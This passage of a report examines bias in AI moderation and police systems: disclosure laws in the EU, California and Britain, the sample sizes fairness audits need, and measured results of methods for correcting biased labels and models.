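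A high score in the index doesn't guarantee that a company will publish the summary the EU requires. IBM and Writer were among the three highest scorers in 2025. A year later, the AI Accountability Lab could not find summaries for four of IBM's models and two of Writer's.

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, a law passed in 2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content, if they are publicly available to Californians. Developers must post on their websites a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

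Two of the topics are more relevant to bias than most of the EU template. The developer must describe the types of labels in a dataset, if it has any, and say whether it cleaned or modified the data and why. A summary could reveal that the developer filtered its text for toxicity, but the law doesn't require it to publish the word list, the share of text the filter removed or the backgrounds of the people who assigned the labels. A company could comply with a sentence such as "we removed low-quality and harmful content", which would be true of nearly every large language model.

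CAIDP, an advocacy organisation, reported in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that several leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were working to comply with the California law. Elon Musk's company xAI instead sued the state in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that its datasets are valuable because competitors don't know what is in them. It also claimed that the law is too vague and unconstitutionally forces it to speak, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*.

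On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which is weaker than ruling that the law is constitutional, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* emphasises.

The company appealed. In July, California's attorney general told the appeals court that the law regulates only commercial speech because it requires disclosure of facts that help consumers choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). American courts generally give governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech than political speech, so the case may depend on whether the judges accept that argument. The Open Markets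 Institute, which joined a brief supporting the state, argues that basic disclosures can help identify bias.

xAI's argument about trade secrets is weak against the general description that California requires. A competitor would gain little from learning that a company filtered its data for toxicity, since its own engineers probably do the same. But a description too general to help competitors may also be too general to help someone looking for bias.

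### Reports on automated moderation

Unlike these two laws, the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to show how accurately their systems moderate posts. All but the smallest platforms must publish regular reports on their moderation, including what they use automated systems for, how accurate those systems are and how often they may make mistakes. The largest platforms must report at least twice a year, break down the accuracy figures by official EU language and say how many people moderate posts in each language.

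The breakdown by language could reveal a problem that an overall average hides, such as a system that works well in English and badly in Estonian. However, it covers only official EU languages, which don't include Arabic. Millions of people in the EU speak Arabic, and the wrongly removed Instagram post described earlier came from an Arab user.

The reports also can't show unequal treatment within a language. Suppose users write a million harmless posts in English, of which 20,000 are in African American English. A system wrongly flags 20 percent of the posts in that dialect and 5 percent of the rest. That makes 4,000 plus 49,000 errors, so the false positive rate for English is 5.3 percent. If the system treated the dialect like other English, the rate would be 5.0 percent. A reader could not infer a fourfold gap from a difference of 0.3 percentage points, especially without knowing what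 the rate would be under equal treatment.

The Act doesn't define the error rate. One platform might have experts check a random sample of its decisions, while another might count the removals it reversed after an appeal. The second method misses wrongful removals that users didn't appeal. If members of some group appeal less often because they don't expect to succeed, the system could appear more accurate for them than it is.

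To find such gaps, researchers need data on individual decisions and some information about the people affected. The Act lets vetted researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, including discrimination. This access is more useful for the purpose than the public reports, but a platform can supply data on users' dialect or ethnicity only if it has collected or can estimate it.

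### High-risk systems and the 2026 amendments

The AI Act has stricter rules for systems it lists as high-risk. The list includes remote facial recognition and several other police tools, such as those that assess whether a person is likely to offend. It may not cover software that forecasts crime by place, as PredPol did, and it doesn't include ordinary content moderation.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger people, affect their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and correct them. It emphasizes feedback loops, where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Developers' technical documentation must cover where the data came from, how they selected and cleaned it, and how people labelled it. The Act refers to datasheets when describing this documentation.

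This documentation is much closer to what an investigator needs than the public summary for general-purpose models, but it goes to regulators and the bodies that certify products, not to the public. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request it when they need it for their work, but a defendant's lawyer or a journalist has no similar right.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of these duties had taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. The rules for police and most other listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

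Systems already in use on the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities have a final deadline. If a French police force starts using a face search system in November 2027 and doesn't change it, the force and the developer have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Until then, the system could return false matches at unequal rates, and these rules would not require anyone to examine the data behind it.

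The amendments also changed who may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. Testing whether a system makes more errors for one ethnic group usually requires data on people's ethnicity, which European privacy law restricts. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. A new Article 4a extends this exception to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. A social network could therefore test its moderation system with data on users' ethnicity or sexuality, and a police force could test software it had bought.

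The extended exception is a permission and doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The AI Act therefore lets social networks leave their moderation systems untested for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have to look for it, but only once the postponed rules apply. In Britain, by contrast, the 2020 judgment against South Wales Police held that a police force has its own legal duty to look into possible discrimination.

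An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must limit and record access, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It may not pass the data to anyone else or let them see it.

These conditions protect people whose ethnicity or sexuality could otherwise be leaked, but they also make the test hard for outsiders to check. If a company reports equal error rates, an independent researcher apparently can't obtain the records behind that claim, and the company may already have deleted them. The company could reduce this problem without sharing individual records by publishing its method, the number of people in each group and the error counts, but the amendment doesn't require this.

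### The planned British law on police biometrics

The AI Act does not cover British police because the United Kingdom has left the EU. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office set out plans for a law on how police and other public bodies use biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies. The plans followed a public consultation that ran from 4 December 2025 to February 2026. The consultation opened on the day the government published the test results for the Police National Database.

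The law would give the bodies it covers specific powers and obligations. The new independent regulator would take over and expand the work of several existing overseers, and could monitor compliance and enforce standards. In the Police National Database case, the Home Office and police chiefs knew of the bias for over a year before the data protection regulator did. A single body with clear responsibility would at least be an obvious place to send such results.

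But these proposals are high-level and not yet law. Whether they would prevent another such delay depends on details that Parliament would have to settle. The most important is whether police must send test results to the regulator as soon as they receive them, or only when it asks. The law could also require police to report the threshold they use and seek approval before lowering it, which would have applied to the decision of October 2024. It could require forces to log every search, which some have failed to do.

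The plans' stated aims include helping police adopt new biometric technology and providing safeguards. Those aims can conflict, as they did when police forces complained that a fairer threshold gave them fewer leads. The plans concern technologies such as facial recognition, so they seem unlikely to cover crime forecasting, where the bias comes from incident records rather than images of people.

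## Trials of methods for detecting and correcting bias

Before anyone can correct a gap between groups, they have to detect it, and a small gap takes a lot of data to detect.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless posts in one dialect and 10 percent in another. An auditor who tests only a few posts may miss the gap by chance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for how many to test. By convention, auditors accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist. They also want an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call 80 percent power. If the false positive rates are p₁ and p₂, and the auditor tests equal numbers from both groups, the number of harmless posts needed from each is:

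n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, n is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 432. For rates of 5 and 6 percent, it is about 8,155. The second gap is a fifth of the size but takes about 19 times as many posts to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. A gap of one percentage point still matters to a large platform, because it means 100,000 more wrongful flags among 10 million harmless posts.

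The cost multiplies when an audit covers more groups. The table shows the total number of harmless posts needed.

| Groups in the audit | To detect 5% against 10% | To detect 5% against 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Two dialects of one language | 864 | 16,310 |
| Two dialects in each of the EU's 24 official languages | 20,736 | 391,440 |
| 30 combinations of five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands | 12,960 | 244,650 |

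Even these totals are too low, because each added comparison is another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier treated everyone equally, comparing 29 of the 30 combinations with the remaining one would still produce one or two apparent gaps on average. A standard remedy is to divide the 5 percent risk of a false alarm among the 29 comparisons, which raises the number of posts needed for each combination from 432 to about 870.

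Auditors can still find some disparities affecting combinations of traits, such as race and age, in moderately large datasets. Cherian and Candès, in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023), searched every combination of race, sex and age group among 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data. They traced the high false positive rate for Black defendants particularly to younger ones. An audit's power to detect bias also depends on the statistical test. *FairTree* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 500 cases, one test kept high power when the minority group was only a fifth of the sample, while another had low power whatever the group proportions.

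### Trusted labels and group membership

The formula requires a count of truly harmless posts, so someone has to establish which posts are harmless. With three annotators for each post, even the smallest audit in the table takes 2,592 judgments. If those annotators share the biases behind the training labels, the audit will miss the errors those biases cause. Paired tests avoid this problem, but they are harder to build for dialects.

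An auditor also has to know which group each post belongs to. Platforms rarely record this, so researchers often infer it with software. Suppose 30 percent of the posts that the software assigns to the second dialect are really in the first. The measured false positive rate for the second dialect is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5, or 8.5 percent, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 800 posts per group instead of 432. An auditor who doesn't know about the software's mistakes will use too few posts and underestimate the gap.

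Posts from small groups are hard to find. If 2 percent of a platform's harmless posts are in the dialect, an auditor needs a random sample of about 21,600 harmless posts to obtain 432 of them. Searching for words typical of the dialect would be quicker, but it would over-represent posts containing those words, as it did in the datasets that Davidson and colleagues studied.

### New labels from targeted communities

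The most direct correction for biased labels is to replace them. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 judgments from 828 Americans on 6,822 posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Black people. Six annotators judged each post, three from the group it mentioned and three from outside it. The posts came from ToxiGen, the partly machine-written collection used in the audit of moderation services. GPT-4o had added a comment before and after 4,302 of them to imitate a conversation.

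Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts. When they disagreed, outsiders usually saw harm where insiders saw none, particularly in posts about women, Jews and LGBTQ+ people. In posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that insiders recognised. Asking outsiders to be more lenient would therefore help some groups and hurt others.

The researchers then trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels and tested it on 669 other posts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the insiders' label.

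| Labels used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Insiders' | 75.2% |

Training on insiders' labels improved accuracy by 10.9 points and training on outsiders' labels improved it by 8, so most of the gain came from training the model for this task, whichever group's labels were used. The difference in accuracy between training on insiders' labels and training on the majority label from both groups combined is only two posts out of 669. Even the 2.9-point advantage over outsiders' labels could partly be chance, since each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points.

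The corrected model was more accurate than the untrained one for all eight groups, with gains ranging from 4.8 percentage points for posts about Jewish people to 18.2 for posts about LGBTQ+ people. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than the corrected model on posts about Black people, at 74.6 percent against 71.8. The accuracy figures count both wrongful flags and missed abuse as errors, and the groups are the people mentioned in posts, not the people who wrote them. The trial therefore doesn't show whether Black users would have fewer harmless posts removed.

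### Automated debiasing of an older dataset

New labels cost money, so researchers have also looked for automatic ways to train a fair classifier on biased data, often with poor results. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several methods on the larger of the two tweet collections in the 2019 dialect study.

In one method, researchers train two models together, then discard the weaker one. The weak model receives only the estimated dialect of each tweet. Its predictions account for whatever dialect alone can explain, so the main model gains less from learning that association. Other methods rebalance the data by keeping only a third of it. Some remove tweets that simple models classify too easily, on the theory that these contain superficial clues, while others keep the tweets that are hardest for a larger model to classify.

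Zhou and colleagues also tried changing labels automatically. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrite tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on tweets in African American English. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and, on average, agreed with 84 percent of them.

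The table shows each classifier's false positive rate on tweets in African American English, then how often it flagged tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.

| Method | False positive rate, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| Weak model absorbs dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
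| Random third of the data | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| Remove easily classified tweets | 16.8% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 4.3 |
| Keep the hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Keep the easiest third | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 |
| Automatic relabelling | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Discarding two-thirds of the tweets at random narrowed the gap between Black and white authors about as much as the method designed to remove the influence of dialect. Keeping only the hardest third did well on the dialect test but left the gap between authors almost unchanged. Relabelling did best on both measures, but the classifier still flagged Black authors about 1.5 times as often as white authors.

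The survey participants' tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups wrote equally toxic tweets. If each group's share of the 12,000 tweets matched its share of the participants, only about 1,100 came from African American authors, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. Relabelling lowered the classifier's overall score slightly, from 92.3 to 91.6 on a measure that combines missed and wrongful flags. The classifier may not have got worse, because the test labels contain the same bias that the method is meant to correct.

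The researchers warned developers not to use their GPT-3 method in practice, because the model had probably been trained on little African American English. They recommended paying people who speak the dialect.

Correcting for offensive words had a clearer drawback. A version of the two-model method that targeted swearwords reduced false positives on tweets with swearing from 64.7 to 43.7 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2 to 89.7 percent because swearing is also a useful sign of abuse.

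### Rebalancing and counterfactual examples

Rebalancing can also mean adding examples or giving some of them more weight. Suppose "gay" appears in 100 toxic training posts and 20 harmless ones. A developer could add 80 harmless posts containing the word, or count each of the 20 five times, so that the word no longer predicts the label. This works only if the labels are right. If half of the 100 toxic labels are wrong, the classifier still learns from 50 mistakes.

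In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) found that how well debiasing methods reduced the disparity for African American English depended heavily on how researchers had assembled the training data.

Counterfactual examples adapt the paired test for training. They are pairs of texts that differ only in the group cue, and a developer trains the model to give both the same answer. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. They had models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

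Before any correction, three language models generally gave the tweets in African American English worse ratings. The gaps grew when the models rated both versions of a tweet side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the mean difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation of that difference) rose by 52 percent. The increase matters for any system that ranks people or posts against one another.

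The researchers then retrained Llama 3.1 8B, using its own rating of the standard version as the target for both versions of a tweet. If it had rated the standard version 4 for articulacy and the other version 2, the target for both became 4. The retraining reduced the average gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, and increased it for others. Different parts of the paper list different traits as improved, so it is unclear which ones did.

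When the model compared the dialects side by side, the gap narrowed for four traits and widened for eight, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The model had learned to match ratings of tweets it saw separately, and this didn't carry over to direct comparisons. Telling the model to be fair sometimes worked better than retraining it, but the results varied more with the wording and between runs.

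### Suppressing group information during training

Adversarial training tries to stop a model from using dialect at all. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, built a system with three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses the numbers to predict whether the tweet is abusive, and an adversary uses them to guess its dialect. After ordinary training, the researchers alternated between two steps:

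1. Train the adversary to guess the dialect from the encoder's numbers.
2. Train the encoder and classifier to detect abuse while making the adversary's guess as close as possible to fifty-fifty.

The second step minimises this sum:

α × (error in detecting abuse) + (1 − α) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 0.5)

The researchers set α to 0.05. Large values easily led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples but does poorly on new ones. Values near zero severely reduced accuracy on both.

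They trained on the same two tweet collections as the 2019 dialect study. The first two columns of figures show the false positive rate for offensive or abusive language in African American English.

| Training data | Before | After | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger collection | 20.9% | 17.7% | 81.2% → 80.3% |
| Smaller collection | 38.3% | 42.6% | 91.9% → 90.7% |

On the larger collection, the method removed about a sixth of the false positives and lowered accuracy by one point. On the smaller one, it raised the false positive rate by 4.3 points. That rise amounts to roughly two tweets, because annotators had labelled 97 percent of that collection's tweets in the dialect toxic, which left only about 50 harmless ones in the test. But the method didn't help on a separate sample of 20,000 tweets either, where the rate went from 23.7 to 24.3 percent. If nearly every example of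 a dialect is labelled toxic, the classifier has very few examples of harmless posts in it to learn from.

Dialect and abuse were also hard to separate. As training continued, the adversary became worse at guessing the dialect, but after six to eight rounds the accuracy of abuse detection also dropped sharply.

A simpler way to use the same idea is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as groups receive more unequal results. Semsar and colleagues describe a version of PredPol's earthquake-based algorithm to which Mohler added such a penalty. It showed a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Equal patrols for each racial group are the right target only if crime is equally common among them or if equality matters more than sending patrols where crime occurs. The correction proposed for the urn model, which discounts crimes that patrols discover, avoids that choice but requires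 good patrol logs.

### Corrections to finished language models

Although models seem to acquire most of their stereotypes early in pretraining, developers usually try to correct finished models because repeating pretraining is expensive. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one bias affects others. In 160 experiments, they applied four methods to ten models with up to seven billion parameters, each time targeting bias related to gender, race, religion or profession.

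Two of the methods look for a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to the group, for example by comparing its representations of "He is" and "She is". They subtract that direction while the model runs, in either one layer or the last five. The third edits some of the model's parameters so that the model assigns equal probability to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The fourth adds an instruction not to stereotype.

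| Method | Experiments in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| Editing parameters | 72.5% |
| Fairness instruction | 45.0% |
| Subtracting a direction, five layers | 42.5% |
| Subtracting a direction, one layer | 35.0% |

Three of the four methods failed more often than they succeeded. The editing method learned from StereoSet, the collection of sentences the researchers also used for testing, so its success may be partly due to this overlap.

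The main result uses a score that combines stereotypes with coherence, meaning the model's ability to prefer a sensible sentence to an unrelated one:

Combined score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

S is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 33 of 160 experiments (20.6 percent). In the 480 tests of biases that the method had not targeted, the score worsened significantly in about 151 (31.5 percent).

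A worse combined score doesn't always mean more stereotyping. Suppose a model has a coherence of 90 and prefers the stereotype 60 percent of the time, for a combined score of 72. A correction that lowers the two figures to 80 and 57 reduces stereotyping, but the combined score falls to 68.8. Some of the damage in the 151 cases probably came from lost coherence, which occurred in seven of the ten models. The researchers also plotted stereotype scores separately and found many cases in which a reduction came with an increase elsewhere. The figures for religion are the least reliable, because they depend on only 78 test items.

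Newer trials of other tasks show that models can respond very differently to the same instruction. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) had models judge how urgently hospital patients needed care, and measured how often changing only the patient's gender changed the answer. An instruction to be fair made one model, Gemini 3 Flash, treat men and women more equally without losing accuracy. The same kind of instruction raised the share of changed answers from 12.7 to 34.3 percent for Mistral Small 3.2, and from 9.9 to 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1 Nano. Removing the patient's name, age and gender from the record cut the share from 11.7 to 0.5 percent for Gemini, but increased it for two other models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) also found no debiasing instruction that worked consistently across models.

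Changing a model's internal numbers can also increase bias. In a test with film recommendations, *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) removed a gender direction from the model Qwen3-32B. The internal measure of bias fell to about an eighth of its previous level, but bias in the recommendations more than doubled, from 0.36 to 0.76. A developer who checked only the internal measure would have missed this increase.

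*Self-Debias* (2026) reported positive results from training a model to notice and correct bias in its own reasoning. The model averaged 81.7 on a mix of fairness and reasoning tests, compared with 77.4 for Qwen2.5. It also did well on school mathematics, so the correction didn't seem to make it less capable. Three models without this training scored 6.7 to 13.5 points lower when told to correct themselves. But an earlier stage of training had already brought the average to 80.6, so the later rounds added only about one point.

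### A separate threshold for each group

A platform can also keep the same model and change how it uses the scores. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.80, a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of group A's harmless posts and 10 percent of group B's. Raising group B's threshold to 0.85 might reduce its rate to 5 percent. But it might also increase the share of group B's harmful posts that the system misses from 20 to 30 percent, or from 40 to 60 posts out of 200. If people often argue with others like themselves, many of the targets of those posts would be members of group B.

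Adjusting the threshold for each group requires identifying the group first, though. A platform usually knows what language a post is in, so thresholds for each language are practical. It would have to rely on error-prone software to identify dialects, and people could add a few words typical of a dialect to an insult to get the more lenient threshold.

Explicit racial thresholds also face legal obstacles. British law generally doesn't let an organisation justify treating someone less favourably because of their race, even if it aims to make outcomes more equal. In the United States, courts apply their strictest test when a public body such as a police force classifies people by race. A 1991 federal law also bans employers from using different cut-off scores for different races in job tests. That ban doesn't cover content moderation, but it shows that lawmakers may object to the method even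 when it reduces a measured gap. A court might also see a threshold based on dialect as a substitute for one based on race.

### Jury learning

The corrections so far assume that there is a right label to recover. Jury learning is for cases where annotators disagree because they hold different values. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. The method has four steps:

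1. Train a model to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new comment.
2. Choose the make-up of a jury, such as twelve seats with half for women and a quarter for Black people.
3. Fill the seats at random with matching annotators from the dataset, predict their ratings and average them.
4. Repeat this with other jurors and take the median of the averages.

A platform can change the jury without collecting new labels. It could also use different juries for different subjects, such as a jury with more women for comments about harassment of women.

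An ordinary classifier, which gives one answer for everybody, missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.61 for the jury model. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65, while for white annotators it fell from 0.87 to 0.60. The ordinary classifier had therefore represented Black annotators' views worst, and the jury model removed most of the difference in error between Black and white annotators.

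Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original data implied, and changed 14 percent of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the changed decisions were better, because there was no agreed standard for judging them.

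Later work gives reason to be careful about what a "Black juror" in such a system represents. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (*Beyond Demographics*, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 annotators. Telling the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it an identification number for that annotator improved them much more. The demographic details hardly helped with annotators it had not seen in training. The model had mostly used unusual combinations of traits to recognise particular people.

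A simulated jury can therefore represent the individuals who labelled the data, but it can't reliably represent other members of their groups. If a platform had only ten Black annotators, it would be consulting the same ten people no matter how many jury seats it gave to Black annotators.

A cheaper alternative is to tell a language model to judge text as a member of a group would, without training it on anyone's labels. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. With no instructions about identity, the models came closest to the ratings of white and college-educated annotators. Giving them an identity moved their answers towards the real ratings of majority groups but away from those of minority groups, which developers would most want the method to include. The effect was strongest for offensiveness.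 It appeared in models tuned to follow instructions but not in the versions before that tuning, so post-training may be the cause.

### From a benchmark score to a deployed system

A correction can succeed on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, without making moderation fairer, partly because the benchmark measures something different from the harm. In the 2021 trial, keeping the hardest third of the data reduced errors on tweets in African American English but not the gap between Black and white authors. StereoSet mainly contains stereotypes common in English-speaking countries, and Chand and colleagues acknowledge criticism that some of its items don't represent harmful stereotypes.

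How an operator runs the model can also change the result. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) examined diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. It compared models before and after correction under 24 combinations of text-generation settings, because their bias depended on those settings. A developer who tested only the default settings could therefore publish a bias score that doesn't apply to a customer's system. The paper also found that one correction method preserved mathematical ability in the two models for which it reports the comparison, while every version of another method reduced that ability.

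Retraining a moderation model to correct bias usually shifts all of its scores, so a threshold that flagged 2 percent of posts before the correction may flag 1 or 4 percent afterwards. Unless the platform resets the threshold, users will experience the effects of both the correction and the change in how many posts are flagged. Human reviewers may also reverse some of the model's decisions, and users may change how they write.

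A platform could measure the combined effect with a randomised trial, sending half its posts to the old model and half to the corrected one. Annotators who don't know which model was used would then check a sample from each half. By the formula above, confirming that a correction had cut a group's false positive rate from 10 to 5 percent would take about 432 harmless posts from that group under each model. A company that already employs thousands of reviewers could afford this, but outsiders can't run such a trial without its cooperation.

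### Who does this research and what data they lack

Universities carried out much of the work described here, sometimes with companies. Zhou and colleagues worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, with support from the US National Science Foundation. The foundation also paid for a fellowship held by one of Xia's co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University. Gordon and colleagues came from Stanford and Apple. Ghimire, who compared toxicity scores for two dialects, is an independent researcher in Nepal.

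Some of the grants seem to be small. Suvarna and colleagues, who include a researcher at Google, thank two programmes at the University of California, Los Angeles, one of which gives seed grants. They paid annotators at least $16 an hour for about 25 to 28 minutes of work, so the minimum bill was around $6,000 if each of the 828 people did one session. A university group can therefore afford to collect better labels for a few thousand posts, and the expense would be trivial for a large platform. These examples can't show how much money the field receives in total or how much companies spend on unpublished work.

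Independent auditors have more trouble getting data than funding. Singh and colleagues point out that auditors typically can't obtain a developer's training or validation data, and may have to run surveys, buy data or pay for each query to a model. They give the example of New York University researchers who were studying disinformation on Facebook until the company cut off their access in 2021.

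Xia and colleagues knew of no dataset labelled for both toxicity and African American English, so they used software to guess the dialect in one case and assumed that every tweet was harmless in another. Zhou and colleagues had 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 people who had stated their race, but only 374 of those people were African American, and nobody had labelled the tweets for toxicity. Suvarna and colleagues had good labels from the communities concerned, but the labelled posts and conversations were largely machine-written.

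Platforms have much of the missing information, including which posts they removed, what score each one received and which removals they reversed on appeal. They often lack reliable data on users' race or dialect, so researchers could recruit volunteers to state their background and share their moderation history, and then check a sample of the decisions. To detect a difference between error rates of 5 and 6 percent, they would still need more than 8,000 harmless posts from each group.
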